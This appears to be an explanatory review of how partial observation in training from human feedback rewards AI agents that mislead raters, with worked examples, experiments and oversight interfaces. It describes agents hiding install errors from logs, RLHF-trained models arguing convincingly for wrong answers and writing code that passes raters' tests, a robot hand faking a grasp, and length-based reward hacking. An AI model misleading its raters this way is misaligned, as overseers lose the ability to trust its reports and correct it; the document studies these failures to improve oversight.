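# Showing human raters what an AI agent did: verbose logs, state annotation, self-reports and audits in training from human feedback

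## What do raters fail to see, and what does training then reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. Developers use it for tasks where it is easier to recognise good work than to write a rule for it, and they used variants of it to train ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama 2. The people who give the judgments, called raters, score single attempts at a task or pick the better of two.

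A rater can read all of a short chat answer. An AI agent's work is harder to judge because the agent runs commands, edits files and opens web pages on someone's behalf, and the rater may see only a log of the run or a closing message. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT's users, who can give an answer a thumbs-up without having seen the web pages the model drew on. Facts the rater can't see can affect the rating only through the rater's guesses about them, but training still pushes the agent towards whatever raises the rating.

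### From comparisons to a trained agent

Training usually starts from an agent that can already attempt the task. The agent produces two attempts, a rater picks the better one, and the developers repeat this many times. They then train a second network, the reward model, to give attempts scores that predict the raters' choices. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, which sets how likely it is to take each action in each situation, towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly. This last stage is affordable because it needs no raters.

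Some vocabulary makes it possible to state exactly what can go wrong. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run of an agent. Its true return is its total value by the rater's own standards, if the rater knew everything about it. The usual mathematical model of a rater allows for slips. Someone who compares trajectories s and s′, with true returns G(s) and G(s′), prefers s with probability

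P(s over s′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [G(s) − G(s′)])),

where β measures how reliably the rater picks the better one. With β = 1, a gap of 1 in value gives a 73% chance of the better choice, and a gap of 2 gives an 88% chance. Since every gap has its own percentage, the percentages reveal the gaps. Given unlimited comparisons, developers could work back to the return of every trajectory, up to a constant that makes no difference to which policy is best.

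This reasoning needs raters who see the trajectories. Lang and colleagues dropped that requirement and kept the rest. In their model the agent has access to the full state of its environment, while the rater gets an observation, written O(s): the part of the trajectory that shows up in the log, say. Any fact missing from it is hidden state. From the observation the rater forms a belief B, a probability for each trajectory that could lie behind what the log shows, and then compares the expected returns under that belief. The learning algorithm knows nothing of this. It treats each choice as a verdict on the trajectory itself, and so what it learns is the observed return:

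G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all trajectories s′.

The observed return of a trajectory is the average true return of all the trajectories the rater thinks could have produced the same observation, weighted by how likely the rater believes each one is. G is the same function on both sides of the formula, so the rater has the right values and can be wrong only about what happened. Two trajectories that produce the same observation get the same observed return, however much their true returns differ.

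### A hidden installation error

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, the Nvidia software that lets programs compute on graphics cards. The rater reads a log. Installing the drivers is worth 1, and successfully installing CUDA is worth 10. A CUDA installation that fails with an error message in the log is worth −5, since a broken installation is worse than none.

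The agent can also discard error messages by adding a short instruction to the install command, so that a success still appears in the log but a failure leaves no trace. A hidden failure is worth −(5 + r), where r ≥ 0 is how much the rater minds the concealment. Stopping after the drivers are installed adds 0. Stopping and a hidden failure produce the same log, which shows that the drivers were installed and contains nothing about CUDA.

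Suppose the rater interprets that silence as a hidden failure with probability h and as the agent having stopped with probability 1 − h. The CUDA step then appears to be worth −h(5 + r), while a visible failure appears at its true value, −5. Hiding the failure looks better to the rater when h(5 + r) < 5, or equivalently when h < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, a rater has to be more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure that silence conceals a failure before concealment stops improving the agent's ratings. At a suspicion of 0.5, the rater scores the hidden failure at −3 when its true value is −6, so the agent gets a better rating for a worse result. (These figures cover only the CUDA step. With the drivers added, the totals are −2 and −5.) A stronger dislike of concealment lowers the threshold, to one half at r = 5.

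An agent cannot know beforehand whether the installation will fail, so the comparison that matters is between policies. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, r is 1 and suspicion is 0.5, the formulas of Lang and colleagues give these averages:

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True return | Observed return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
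| Installs CUDA with error messages suppressed | 3 | 4.5 |

The rater would want the middle row, but training selects the last one. The loss is only half a point here, but it grows with r. The rater also thinks things are going better than they are, which matters for every later decision about the agent. The researchers simulated the example with a synthetic rater whose choices followed the formula, fitted a reward model to those choices, and computed its best policy. As they varied the penalty and the suspicion, the learned behaviour switched from hiding to normal logging at the threshold they had derived. No person took part, so the simulation checks the derivation but doesn't show how people read a silent log.

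### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues describe such failures in general by splitting the rater's misjudgment into two errors. A trajectory's overestimation error is the amount by which its observed return exceeds its true return, or zero if it does not. Its underestimation error is the amount by which the observed return falls short of the true return, or zero if it does not. Each error is averaged over the trajectories a policy produces, and the policy's averages are always compared with those of the best policy by the rater's true standards.

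A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its observed return are both higher than the best policy's. The agent that suppresses error messages meets both conditions. Raters overestimate its return by 1.5 on average, compared with 0 for the honest installer, and its observed return is 4.5, compared with 3.5 for the honest installer.

In overjustification, the opposite problem, the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy, so raters are better informed about its merits, but it also has a lower true return. The same example produces it with different numbers. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten and the rater is 90% suspicious. The best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, for a true return of 1, but that leaves a silent log, which this rater values at −4.4. Attempting the CUDA installation in full view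 has a true return of −2.5, and the rater values it correctly, so training selects it. The agent attempts an installation that will probably fail to show that it isn't hiding a failed one. In a second example from the paper, the agent turns on long logs that the rater would rather not read, for the same reason.

Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, used household chores to explain deceptive inflation and overjustification to Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, a podcast interview of June 2024. In his example of deceptive inflation, a child who has been told to clean the house but would rather play sweeps the dirt under the couch. In his example of overjustification, the child takes every trip with the broom through the living room so that his parents, who are trying to watch television, see him at work. This slows the cleaning and spoils their programme. Emmons saw overjustification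 more as a trade-off between two things people want, good work and good information about the work, than as a new danger. Filan suggested that agents have to put effort into disproving concealment only because raters have reason to worry about it.

Neither definition mentions intent. The paper's notion of deception comes from earlier work, which defines it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Trial and error can produce this behaviour without any plan to mislead. If an agent sometimes suppresses error messages, it gets better ratings in the runs where it does, and the algorithm then makes it do so more often. Training can also affect how the agent presents events outside its control. In one of the paper's further examples, training favours a policy that covers up a bad starting position. In another version of that example, it favours a policy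 that gives up some reward to advertise a good one.

Sufficiently wary raters would solve the problem in the first set of numbers, but not when the success rate is below one third. Stopping is then the right policy, but it always leaves the ambiguous log. A silent attempt leaves that log only when the installation fails, and otherwise produces a success message, which raters welcome. The silent attempt therefore looks better to raters than stopping at every level of suspicion, as long as success is possible. Low suspicion trains an agent that hides its failures, high suspicion trains one that displays its pointless attempts, and no level in between produces the right policy.

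### Why at least one of them must occur

Theorem 4.5, the paper's central result, extends this beyond the example. It assumes that observations are deterministic, so a given state always looks the same to the rater. It also assumes that the rater's choices follow expected return under a belief, with the slips described above, and that the learning algorithm interprets those choices as judgments of the full trajectory. Under these assumptions, a best-looking policy that is not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best policy that is not the best-looking one.

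The proof is mostly arithmetic. For any trajectory, the observed return minus the true return equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, because one error is always zero and the other equals the size of the gap. The same holds for a policy's average returns and errors. For the agent that hides errors, 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 − 0.

The policy that training selects has a higher observed return than the truly best policy, because training maximises observed return, and a lower true return, because the best policy has the highest true return possible. The gap between observed and true return is therefore wider for the selected policy. This gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so it can widen only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. By definition, more overestimation together with a higher observed return is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together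 with a lower true return is overjustification, so the selected policy must show at least one of them.

The result also applies to direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, because it too ends up fitting what raters believed. The result does not predict how large the loss will be. Some misjudgments are harmless, as in constructed cases where raters overestimate the best policy and training still picks it.

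The analysis assumes that raters calculate expected values over all possible runs of a computer, which people do not do. The paper acknowledges this, but argues that its rater is a generous idealisation and that real raters will cause problems at least as bad. A further example supports this argument. An agent has three actions. The first is the best, and its outcome usually looks the same to the rater as the second's, but it sometimes misfires and produces the visibly different outcome of the third. If raters favour the shared appearance, training picks the second action, because it never misfires. If they favour the different outcome, training picks the third, so no pattern of choices, rational or otherwise, leads to the best action.

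The exception, in theory, is a rater who knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about its environment. Such a rater would assign every policy its true average return even without watching. But raters judge an agent whose policy is still changing, and their expectations help to change it. As Filan put it to Emmons, training produces an agent that overjustifies if raters expect deception and one that deceives if they expect none, so it is hard to find a belief that matches the agent it produces.

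### What happened with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence from real people. Participants judged the output of language models before and after RLHF, without being told which was which. Nobody designed the training to produce misleading answers.

The researchers used two tasks for which they knew the right answers. In question answering, the model chose between two answers about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five participants, all native English speakers with experience in this kind of reading, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, though most people would need several times that to read the passage properly. In programming, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they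 could run it on their own tests. Participants earned more for correct verdicts.

For question answering, the team trained with two reward models, one fitted to evaluations of this task and one fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

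| Training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False positives, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

A false positive here is a wrong output that a participant accepted as right. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 in programming, while the models became barely more correct. In the first row, participants' accuracy ended up below chance. Those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. The increase in errors was widespread, with between 71% and 90% of participants, depending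 on the set-up, making more errors after training than before.

The trained models' errors were harder to detect. Their arguments for false answers were more consistent and made more convincing use of invented statistics and selected quotations. Their faulty programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so participants resorted to testing them, and the programs tended to pass the few tests that participants wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test from the participants but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its mistake was easy to find.

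Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which indicates that the fault lay in the flawed reward signal rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment does not test Theorem 4.5, because participants could see the whole passage and the whole program but had limited time. It also compares the trained model with the model before training, while the theorem compares it with the best possible policy. Still, if a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, accepting a wrong answer is an overestimation error. Training increased overestimation and approval, with almost no gain in real quality. That is very close to deceptive inflation, and it appeared even with the task-specific reward, which came from people who had judged without a time limit.

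The numbers may not generalize to current agents, because the models were small by present standards, with about 7 billion parameters each, and produced single answers rather than long runs of actions. I think the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Later findings are less direct evidence on this question. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) discusses that episode alongside earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people comparing answers tend to prefer the ones that match their own beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes makes models less truthful. However, *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared six public models trained on either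 demonstrations or preferences and found no evidence that preference training consistently increases "faking". This is a different measure from the one in Wen's experiment.

### Where a remedy can act

The formula for the observed return shows that one place to intervene is the rater's view. If the log recorded whether each command had succeeded, even if the agent hid the error messages, raters could tell a hidden failure from an early stop and would rate the hidden failure at its true value of −6.

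The agent can also report what happened. If it wrote "the CUDA installation failed", the rater would learn the same fact with almost no effort, provided the statement was true. Lang and colleagues' model leaves this out, because its observations depend on the state of the environment and never directly on what the agent chooses to report. They do note the danger of false reports, giving the example of a system that manages someone's savings and reports gains that do not exist.

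Raters can check the agent's work with more time, better tools or an assistant that looks for mistakes, and someone can inspect the full record of some runs. Since full inspection takes a lot of work, the authors suggest combining a few judgments based on it with many quicker ones.

The last place to address this is the learning algorithm. If it were given what raters saw and what they tended to believe about what they didn't see, it could in some cases infer from their choices what they value.

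## Does it help to make the agent log more?

Fuller logs don't always help, though they are the simplest remedy when raters misjudge an agent because its log leaves things out. In their second example, Lang and colleagues let the agent log more, but training never selects the policy the rater would want. It selects either an agent that logs too much or one that doesn't do the work.

### When a success leaves no message

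The agent installs Python, which produces a success message, and then has three options for NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. It can stop. It can install NumPy with default logging, which prints errors but nothing if the installation succeeds. Or it can install NumPy with verbose logging, which shows a success in a long log that the rater would rather not see.

A working NumPy is worth 5 and a failed attempt −1. A verbose log takes r off the value of a success. Failures always show up as errors, so the rater is uncertain in only one case, when the log contains Python's success message and nothing else. The agent may have stopped, or it may have installed NumPy silently. Let d be the probability that the rater gives to a silent success, and p the chance that an attempt succeeds. Leaving out Python, which adds the same amount to every option, the average values are:

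| What the agent does about NumPy | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 5d |
| Installs it silently | 5p − (1 − p) | 5pd − (1 − p) |
| Installs it with a verbose log | (5 − r)p − (1 − p) | (5 − r)p − (1 − p) |

With p = 0.5 and r = 1, a pessimistic rater (d = 0.1) and an optimistic one (d = 0.9) see the options like this:

| What the agent does about NumPy | True value | To the pessimist | To the optimist |
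|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Installs it silently | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs it with a verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The pessimist's ratings train an agent that logs verbosely, and the optimist's train one that doesn't install NumPy at all. The switch comes where stopping and verbose logging look equally good, at

q = (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5,

which is 0.3 here. If d is below q, training selects the verbose log. If d is above q, it selects stopping.

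Silent installation is truly the best option whenever p is above 1/6, but no value of d makes training select it. The rater values stopping more than silent installation by (1 − p)(5d + 1), which is positive as long as failure is possible. A silent installation that succeeds leaves the same log as stopping, and one that fails leaves an error. An agent that stops therefore gets the same rating as one that silently succeeds, without risking a visible failure. Emmons made the more general point to Filan that if training simply ranks runs by how good people think they are, an excellent run whose merits nobody can see never ranks first.

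Under Theorem 4.5, such cases must involve deceptive inflation or overjustification, and this example has both. The verbose agent overjustifies, since it gives up half a point to avoid being underrated. The agent that stops shows deceptive inflation, because the optimist overestimates it by 4.5. The agent that stops also meets the formal definition of overjustification, because it has a lower true return than the silent installer but avoids the underestimation, which averages 0.25 for the silent installer. The definition is therefore broader than its name suggests, since an agent that does nothing is not trying to inform the rater.

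Verbose logging is the smaller of the two mistakes, worth 0.5 less than the best policy, while stopping is worth 2 less. Training also leads to verbose logging only when its true value is above zero, so in this example raters who are too suspicious always do less harm than raters who are too trusting. In the interview, Filan suggested that people who mind overjustification less than deception may want to be "a little bit paranoid" when they rate.

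Lang and colleagues checked the threshold with a synthetic rater, as they had for the hidden installation error. The trained agent behaved as predicted except in four cases, where it logged verbosely even though the formula predicted it would stop doing so.

### Optional and compulsory logging

If raters didn't mind reading a long log, its penalty, r, would be 0. Lang and colleagues do not work out that case, but their formula covers it. A verbose installation is then worth 2.0, as much as a silent one, and the threshold rises only from 0.3 to 0.4. The optimist still values stopping at 4.5, so training still selects stopping. Removing the penalty therefore eliminates the whole loss for raters who are suspicious enough, but does not help those who trust silence.

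Now suppose the log is compulsory, so every NumPy installation has to use the verbose setting and the agent cannot turn it off. Silence then means that the agent did not install NumPy, and a rater who knows the rule sets d to 0. The rater values stopping at 0 and installing at 1.5, which are their true values, so training selects the installation. By the same formulas (this calculation is not in the paper either), the verbose installation is worth p × r less than a silent one, or 0.5 less here. If r were above 4, the agent would rightly prefer stopping to a verbose installation, and the rule would lose the full 2 points that a silent installation would have been worth.

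Compulsory logging helps only if it changes what the rater believes. An optimistic rater who doesn't know about the rule still takes missing log output as a sign that the agent probably succeeded, values stopping at 4.5, and trains an agent that stops. Developers who make logging compulsory therefore also have to tell raters what the log would have contained if the agent had done the work.

In the example of the hidden installation error, the same approach has no downside, because normal logging carries no penalty there. If the agent cannot suppress error messages and the rater knows it, the rater can infer from a log that doesn't mention CUDA that the agent stopped. Training then selects the right policy whether CUDA installs successfully half the time or one time in ten. Compulsory logging is most attractive in cases like this, where the missing fact fits in a line that raters are happy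 to read.

### Why silence might give itself away

Developers might not need to require logging if raters learned to distrust agents that leave things out. Economists have studied the same question for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of what is now called the unravelling argument, which concludes that sellers will reveal what they know without being forced.

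Suppose there are equally many products of each quality from 1 to 10. Sellers can prove a product's quality at no cost, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no seller reveals anything, buyers expect 5.5, so everyone selling a product of quality 6 or more gains by proving it. Buyers who understand this expect only 3 from a silent seller, the average of the remaining qualities. Sellers of 4 and 5 then prove their quality too, and buyers lower their expectation to 2. This continues until only sellers of quality 1 stay silent, so buyers can infer that any product without proof has quality 1.

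The NumPy example can unravel in a similar way, although Lang and colleagues do not analyse it like this. Suppose an agent always installs NumPy silently and the rater knows this. Silence then always means success, so d is 1. The rater correctly values this agent at 2.0 but would give a value of 5 to an agent that stopped installing NumPy, so further training leads the agent to stop. If the rater discovers that a silent log no longer means NumPy works, d falls to 0 and verbose logging gets the best ratings. The process ends there, because an agent that always logs verbosely produces no silent logs that could contradict the rater's suspicion. Voluntary disclosure therefore results in the same policy as a compulsory log and loses the same amount, p × r.

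Filan compared overjustification to costly signalling in economics, where people give something up to demonstrate a quality they really have. Emmons pointed out that the signaller normally bears the loss, whereas an agent that overjustifies gets a better rating and the people who wanted the work done bear the loss.

Unravelling depends on people drawing the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether they do, using a laboratory game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information and a receiver then had to act. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. With such feedback, senders' behaviour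 eventually moved towards full disclosure.

Raters who never find out whether NumPy was on the machine are like the receivers who got no feedback. The experiment therefore gives some reason to expect them to be closer to the optimist than to the pessimist, although it did not involve AI systems and does not show how large d is. Training doesn't need accurate expectations like the senders', because trial and error adjusts the agent's behavior to how raters react to silence. Optional logging is a weak remedy under these conditions. A compulsory log removes the need to interpret silence, but the rater then has to read the log.

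### Time spent reading

A longer log can cause three problems for raters. It takes more time to read, and if raters resent that, they give lower ratings, which pushes the agent toward shorter logs. Raters can also miss important facts in a long log and misjudge the run, even though the record is complete. Finally, they may take length as a sign of good work and give higher ratings, which trains the agent to write even longer logs.

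In the NumPy example, r stands for the first drawback. Lang and colleagues illustrate it with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. A 15-minute account of the past week leaves 45 minutes to discuss what to do next. An account that fills the hour is more informative, but the adviser would prefer the shorter one. Emmons made a related point about tools for inspecting what an agent did on a computer or the internet. Developers have to pay to build them and raters have to spend time using them, and he thought one could in principle weigh that money and time against the improvement in the agent.

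None of the work discussed here measures r for the logs of real agents, and it probably varies a great deal. Lang and colleagues expect real logs to run to thousands of lines. A rater with a fixed amount of time has to skip parts of such a log, so the extra length raises the risk of missing something instead of adding to the time spent.

### Facts buried in a complete log

In another experiment, reported in *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) did not let the sender stay silent. In each round, a computer drew a secret number from 1 to 10 and showed it to the sender, who had to report it truthfully but could choose the length of the report, from the number itself to a list of 20 positive and negative whole numbers that added up to it. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a high one. In the main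 sessions, 294 people played 30 rounds, switching between the roles at random, and learned the true number after each round.

The average report contained almost ten numbers, although by the unravelling argument only senders with a 1 should have had any use for a long report, because everyone else would want to distinguish themselves from worse cases. More than 72% of senders with a 1 or a 2 sent at least 15 numbers, and more than 72% of those with a 9 or a 10 sent five or fewer.

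The tactic worked. Receivers guessed 1.18 too high on average when the secret number was 1, and 0.94 too high when it was 2. They guessed only about 0.4 too low when it was 9 or 10. The average size of their errors was 0.24 for reports of a single number and 1.28 for reports of 20. The second figure includes random guesses that the computer made for receivers who ran out of time, but without them it is still 1.01. Jin and colleagues suggest that the errors on one-number reports may come from receivers who guessed high on purpose, to reward a sender for openly reporting a low number.

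Feedback moved senders towards full disclosure when they could stay silent, but it did not stop them from sending long reports. The reason, judging by the receivers' own statements, may be that receivers knew senders used long lists to hide low numbers but overrated their own ability to add the lists up. Someone who adds 20 numbers in a hurry and gets 5 should guess lower than 5, because the sum may be wrong and most long lists come from senders with low numbers, but an overconfident receiver still guesses 5. The later journal version of *Complex Disclosure* is more cautious about the cause and says that receivers may also have been naive about why senders made their reports complicated.

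Adding up numbers is not much like reading a log, and the senders in this game were trying to mislead, which an agent in training need not be doing. But the result matters for compulsory logging, because receivers overestimated the bad cases even though the reports were complete and true. Jin and colleagues give the energy company Enron as a real example. Its filings disclosed its creative accounting, but the information was buried in thousands of pages and few readers could understand it.

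The numbers from the CUDA example give an estimate of the effect on training, though Lang and colleagues do not make this calculation. Suppose a CUDA installation succeeds one time in four and every failure appears in the log. Attempting it is then worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 5 = −1.25, so the agent should stop. Now suppose the log is so long that raters miss half of the errors, and assume in those cases that the agent did not attempt the installation. An average failure then appears to reduce the reward by only 2.5, the attempt looks worth +0.63, and training favours it. The raters overestimate the agent's work as they would if it had hidden errors, even though it hid nothing. If some ways of working produce longer logs in which errors are harder to find, training will favour those too, for the same reason.

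Jin and colleagues cite evidence that firms that have to disclose some aspects of their performance may put their resources into those and neglect the others. Firms have also exploited the definitions of the statistics they have to publish. Similarly, an agent might do well on whatever the log has to record and poorly on the rest.

One response has been to regulate the format of disclosures as well as their content. In 2015 the US consumer finance regulator merged two sets of mortgage disclosures into standard forms that specify both format and content. A logging rule could similarly require the outcome of each step in a fixed place at the top, with the full output below it. That would keep the record complete without letting the agent choose how to present it.

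### Length mistaken for quality

Raters may also favour a long log simply because it is long. The evidence comes mostly from reward models, which can learn a preference for length from raters' choices. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarises three 2024 studies of chat models. In one, Singhal and colleagues trained a model with a reward based only on the length of its answers, and this reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF had brought over training on demonstrations.

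In the second study, Dubois and colleagues adjusted for answer length in AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which one language model judges other models' answers. This raised the test's agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the judge model favoured length more than Chatbot Arena's users did. In the third study, Huang and colleagues removed the part of reward models' scores that length could explain. Across 33 reward models, this raised the average score on RewardBench, a test of how well such models pick the better answer, by 3.11 points.

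The problem persists in later work, though its form has changed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the task better). It links this to people's difficulty in evaluating complex answers. The survey also reports a strong length bias in process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. In reasoning models, it describes a newer variant called "stalling tokens", which arises especially when the reward model favours dense logical steps.

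Longer output can make a model less accurate. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites a study in which models trained with RLHF wrote out long calculations for trivial problems. The calculations often introduced errors, and the models were less accurate than when they gave short, direct answers.

Reward models are no longer biased only towards longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested them on grade-school maths questions, whose answers can be shortened or padded without becoming wrong. The padded correct answers averaged 477 words. An older reward model, based on the language model DeBERTa, scored the verbose versions higher, but some of the best current reward models had overcorrected and penalised them. The work aimed to remove differences in reward that come from length alone, so that a wrong answer does not outscore a correct one because of its length. It did not aim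 to make reward models ignore length altogether.

These studies concern chat answers and mathematical reasoning, and do not measure how much a longer log raises people's ratings of an agent. The evidence on human raters is also mostly indirect, coming from models trained on their choices. A length bias is therefore plausible for agents, but its size is unknown. Even a small bias could matter. In the NumPy example with compulsory verbose logging, r = 1, and a success rate of one in ten, an attempt is worth −0.5, so the agent should stop. If raters give half a point or more of undeserved credit to any run with a long log, training no longer rewards stopping more than attempting.

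*CoLD* (2025) is one of several corrections for wordiness that developers have tried. It adjusts the scores of process reward models, which score each step of reasoning. It subtracts a penalty proportional to the step's length. It also trains a second component to estimate how much of the score comes from wordy style, such as redundant phrasing, and subtracts that too. The length penalty is a safeguard for unusually long steps, on which the trained component can become unreliable.

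Correcting a bias can also cause problems. *One Bias After Another* cites earlier findings that methods for removing length bias often overcorrect and worsen performance. The full title of *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) raises another concern, that correcting a single bias redirects training pressure, presumably towards other features that increase the score.

A length penalty carries an additional risk for agents' logs, because the long log may be the only one that contains the fact the rater needs. In the NumPy example, the penalty has the same effect on training as a higher r. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, automatically deducting 3 points from every verbose success lowers the threshold q to zero. Verbose logging then appears to have no value, and any optimism about silence is enough for training to select the agent that stops. The penalty, meant to discourage padding, would have removed the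 agent's only incentive to disclose its work. To avoid this, developers would have to compare long and short logs of runs in which the same things happened, and correct only for the difference in their ratings.

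## What changes when raters are shown the state itself, or the outcome?

Developers can show raters the specific fact they are missing instead of giving them a longer log to read. They can also ask for a rating only after raters have seen what the work led to. Both methods are meant to make good and bad runs look different to the rater.

### A robot hand that seemed to grasp

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of video clips. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors spent three to five seconds on a typical pair. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same method, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared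 to be grasping it.

From the camera's position, a hand in front of the object looked much like a hand around it, so both had about the same observed return. Raters in these experiments could mark a pair of clips as impossible to compare, and the researchers then left that pair out of the data. That option only helps raters who realise they can't tell what happened, and these raters thought they were looking at a grasp.

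OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so raters could easily judge depth. The lines are a state-revealing annotation, meaning information added to the rater's view from the environment or the record of the run, not from the agent's own words.

The fix was simple because someone had already noticed the trick and knew that raters needed to see depth. The lines would not have exposed a different trick, such as closing the hand around an object too loosely to lift it. Developers of an agent that works for hours across files, websites and accounts rarely know in advance which hidden fact raters will need.

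### Displays for software agents

The closest equivalents of the white lines for software agents are file diffs, test results, checks of the end state and records of tool use.

A file difference, or diff, lists what the agent added to a file and removed from it. Its main weakness is that it can list too many changes to check easily. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) gives the example of one lookup formula that changes 500 cells. An ordinary diff would highlight all 500, whereas the paper's system, PISTA, shows the formula once with an explanation. Participants in its user study said this was the feature that made checking manageable instead of exhausting. The formula comes from the spreadsheet itself, but the explanation could be wrong if its source is unreliable.

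Test results summarise a program's behaviour in a line or two, but they cover only the behaviour that someone wrote a test for. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SilentSwap, a set of cases that show what a passing test suite can miss. The researchers took software projects with detailed documentation and, in each one, made five changes that contradicted the documentation. They kept a change only if the project's existing tests still passed and a new test, written for that purpose, failed. In one example, the altered program scores answers by similarity of meaning instead of exact match, which changes what a given score means.

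The set contains 500 such changes. A rater who sees only that all the tests passed has no reason to rate the altered program below the original. Sun and colleagues used the set to test AI models that review agents' work, so the results do not show how many of the changes a person would find by reading the code.

An end-state check looks at what exists after the run, such as a saved file or the contents of a shopping cart, because a screen can look finished when the agent has saved nothing. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers and phones, reports that agents remain unreliable on tasks where success depends on confirming a saved or exported file. An end-state check can still miss changes it doesn't inspect, such as when it confirms that the exported file exists but not that the agent left other files intact.

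Tool records contain the commands an agent issued, the responses it got and screenshots. Raters need them because the agent's description of a step can be wrong. In the preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one visible in the screenshot. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a participant using an agent to order a pizza believed a log entry that said the agent had added three items to the cart, although the browser showed only two.

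### Whether people judge agents better

Three small experiments from 2026 measured whether better displays help people check an agent's work. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people factual questions about a research agent's runs, such as how it had spent its time and what files it had produced. Participants used either a standard dashboard or a new interface with timelines, file previews and separate views of the agent's actions. Both gave access to the same categories of information, so the experiment tested only how the record was arranged.

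In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) studied agents that look things up on the web. They first examined 96 runs by hand. The average run had 12.3 steps and visited 5.2 pages, but checking the answer required only 3.1 of the steps and 2.2 of the pages. Their system uses a language model to pick out the pages needed to check an answer, then reopens them with the agent's searches, filters and scroll positions in place and highlights the relevant parts. Fourteen people checked eight answers each, half of which were wrong. They alternated between this system and an ordinary chat interface with links to sources, and could consult the step-by-step record in both.

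In the last of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked twelve employees of a large technology firm to judge eight answers from a web agent. Half of the answers were again wrong. The baseline interface showed the agent's full text record with screenshots. The new interface added a checklist of the task's requirements, a list of the agent's assumptions, and links from each entry to the relevant part of the record.

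| Experiment | People | Average seconds, old and new display | Correct, old and new display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | 145 → 90 | 80% → 93% |
| Zhang and colleagues (times for correct answers only) | 14 | 168 → 130 | 75.0% → 82.1% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 | 233 → 221 | 72.9% → 77.1% |

People were faster with the new display in all three experiments, though only slightly in the last. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The gain in the first experiment was statistically significant, but one very low score with the old dashboard contributed to it, and participants had to find facts rather than judge the quality of the work. In the experiment with web pages, 46 of 56 answers were correct with the new display and 42 of 56 with the old, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants found the right one 19 times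 out of 28 with the new display and 17 times with the old.

The small improvement in the last experiment came entirely from participants rejecting fewer right answers. The number of judgments in each group of answers can be worked out from the published averages. Participants rejected two right answers with the old interface and none with the new, and they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each. In Lang and colleagues' terms, the new display reduced underestimation but did not change overestimation.

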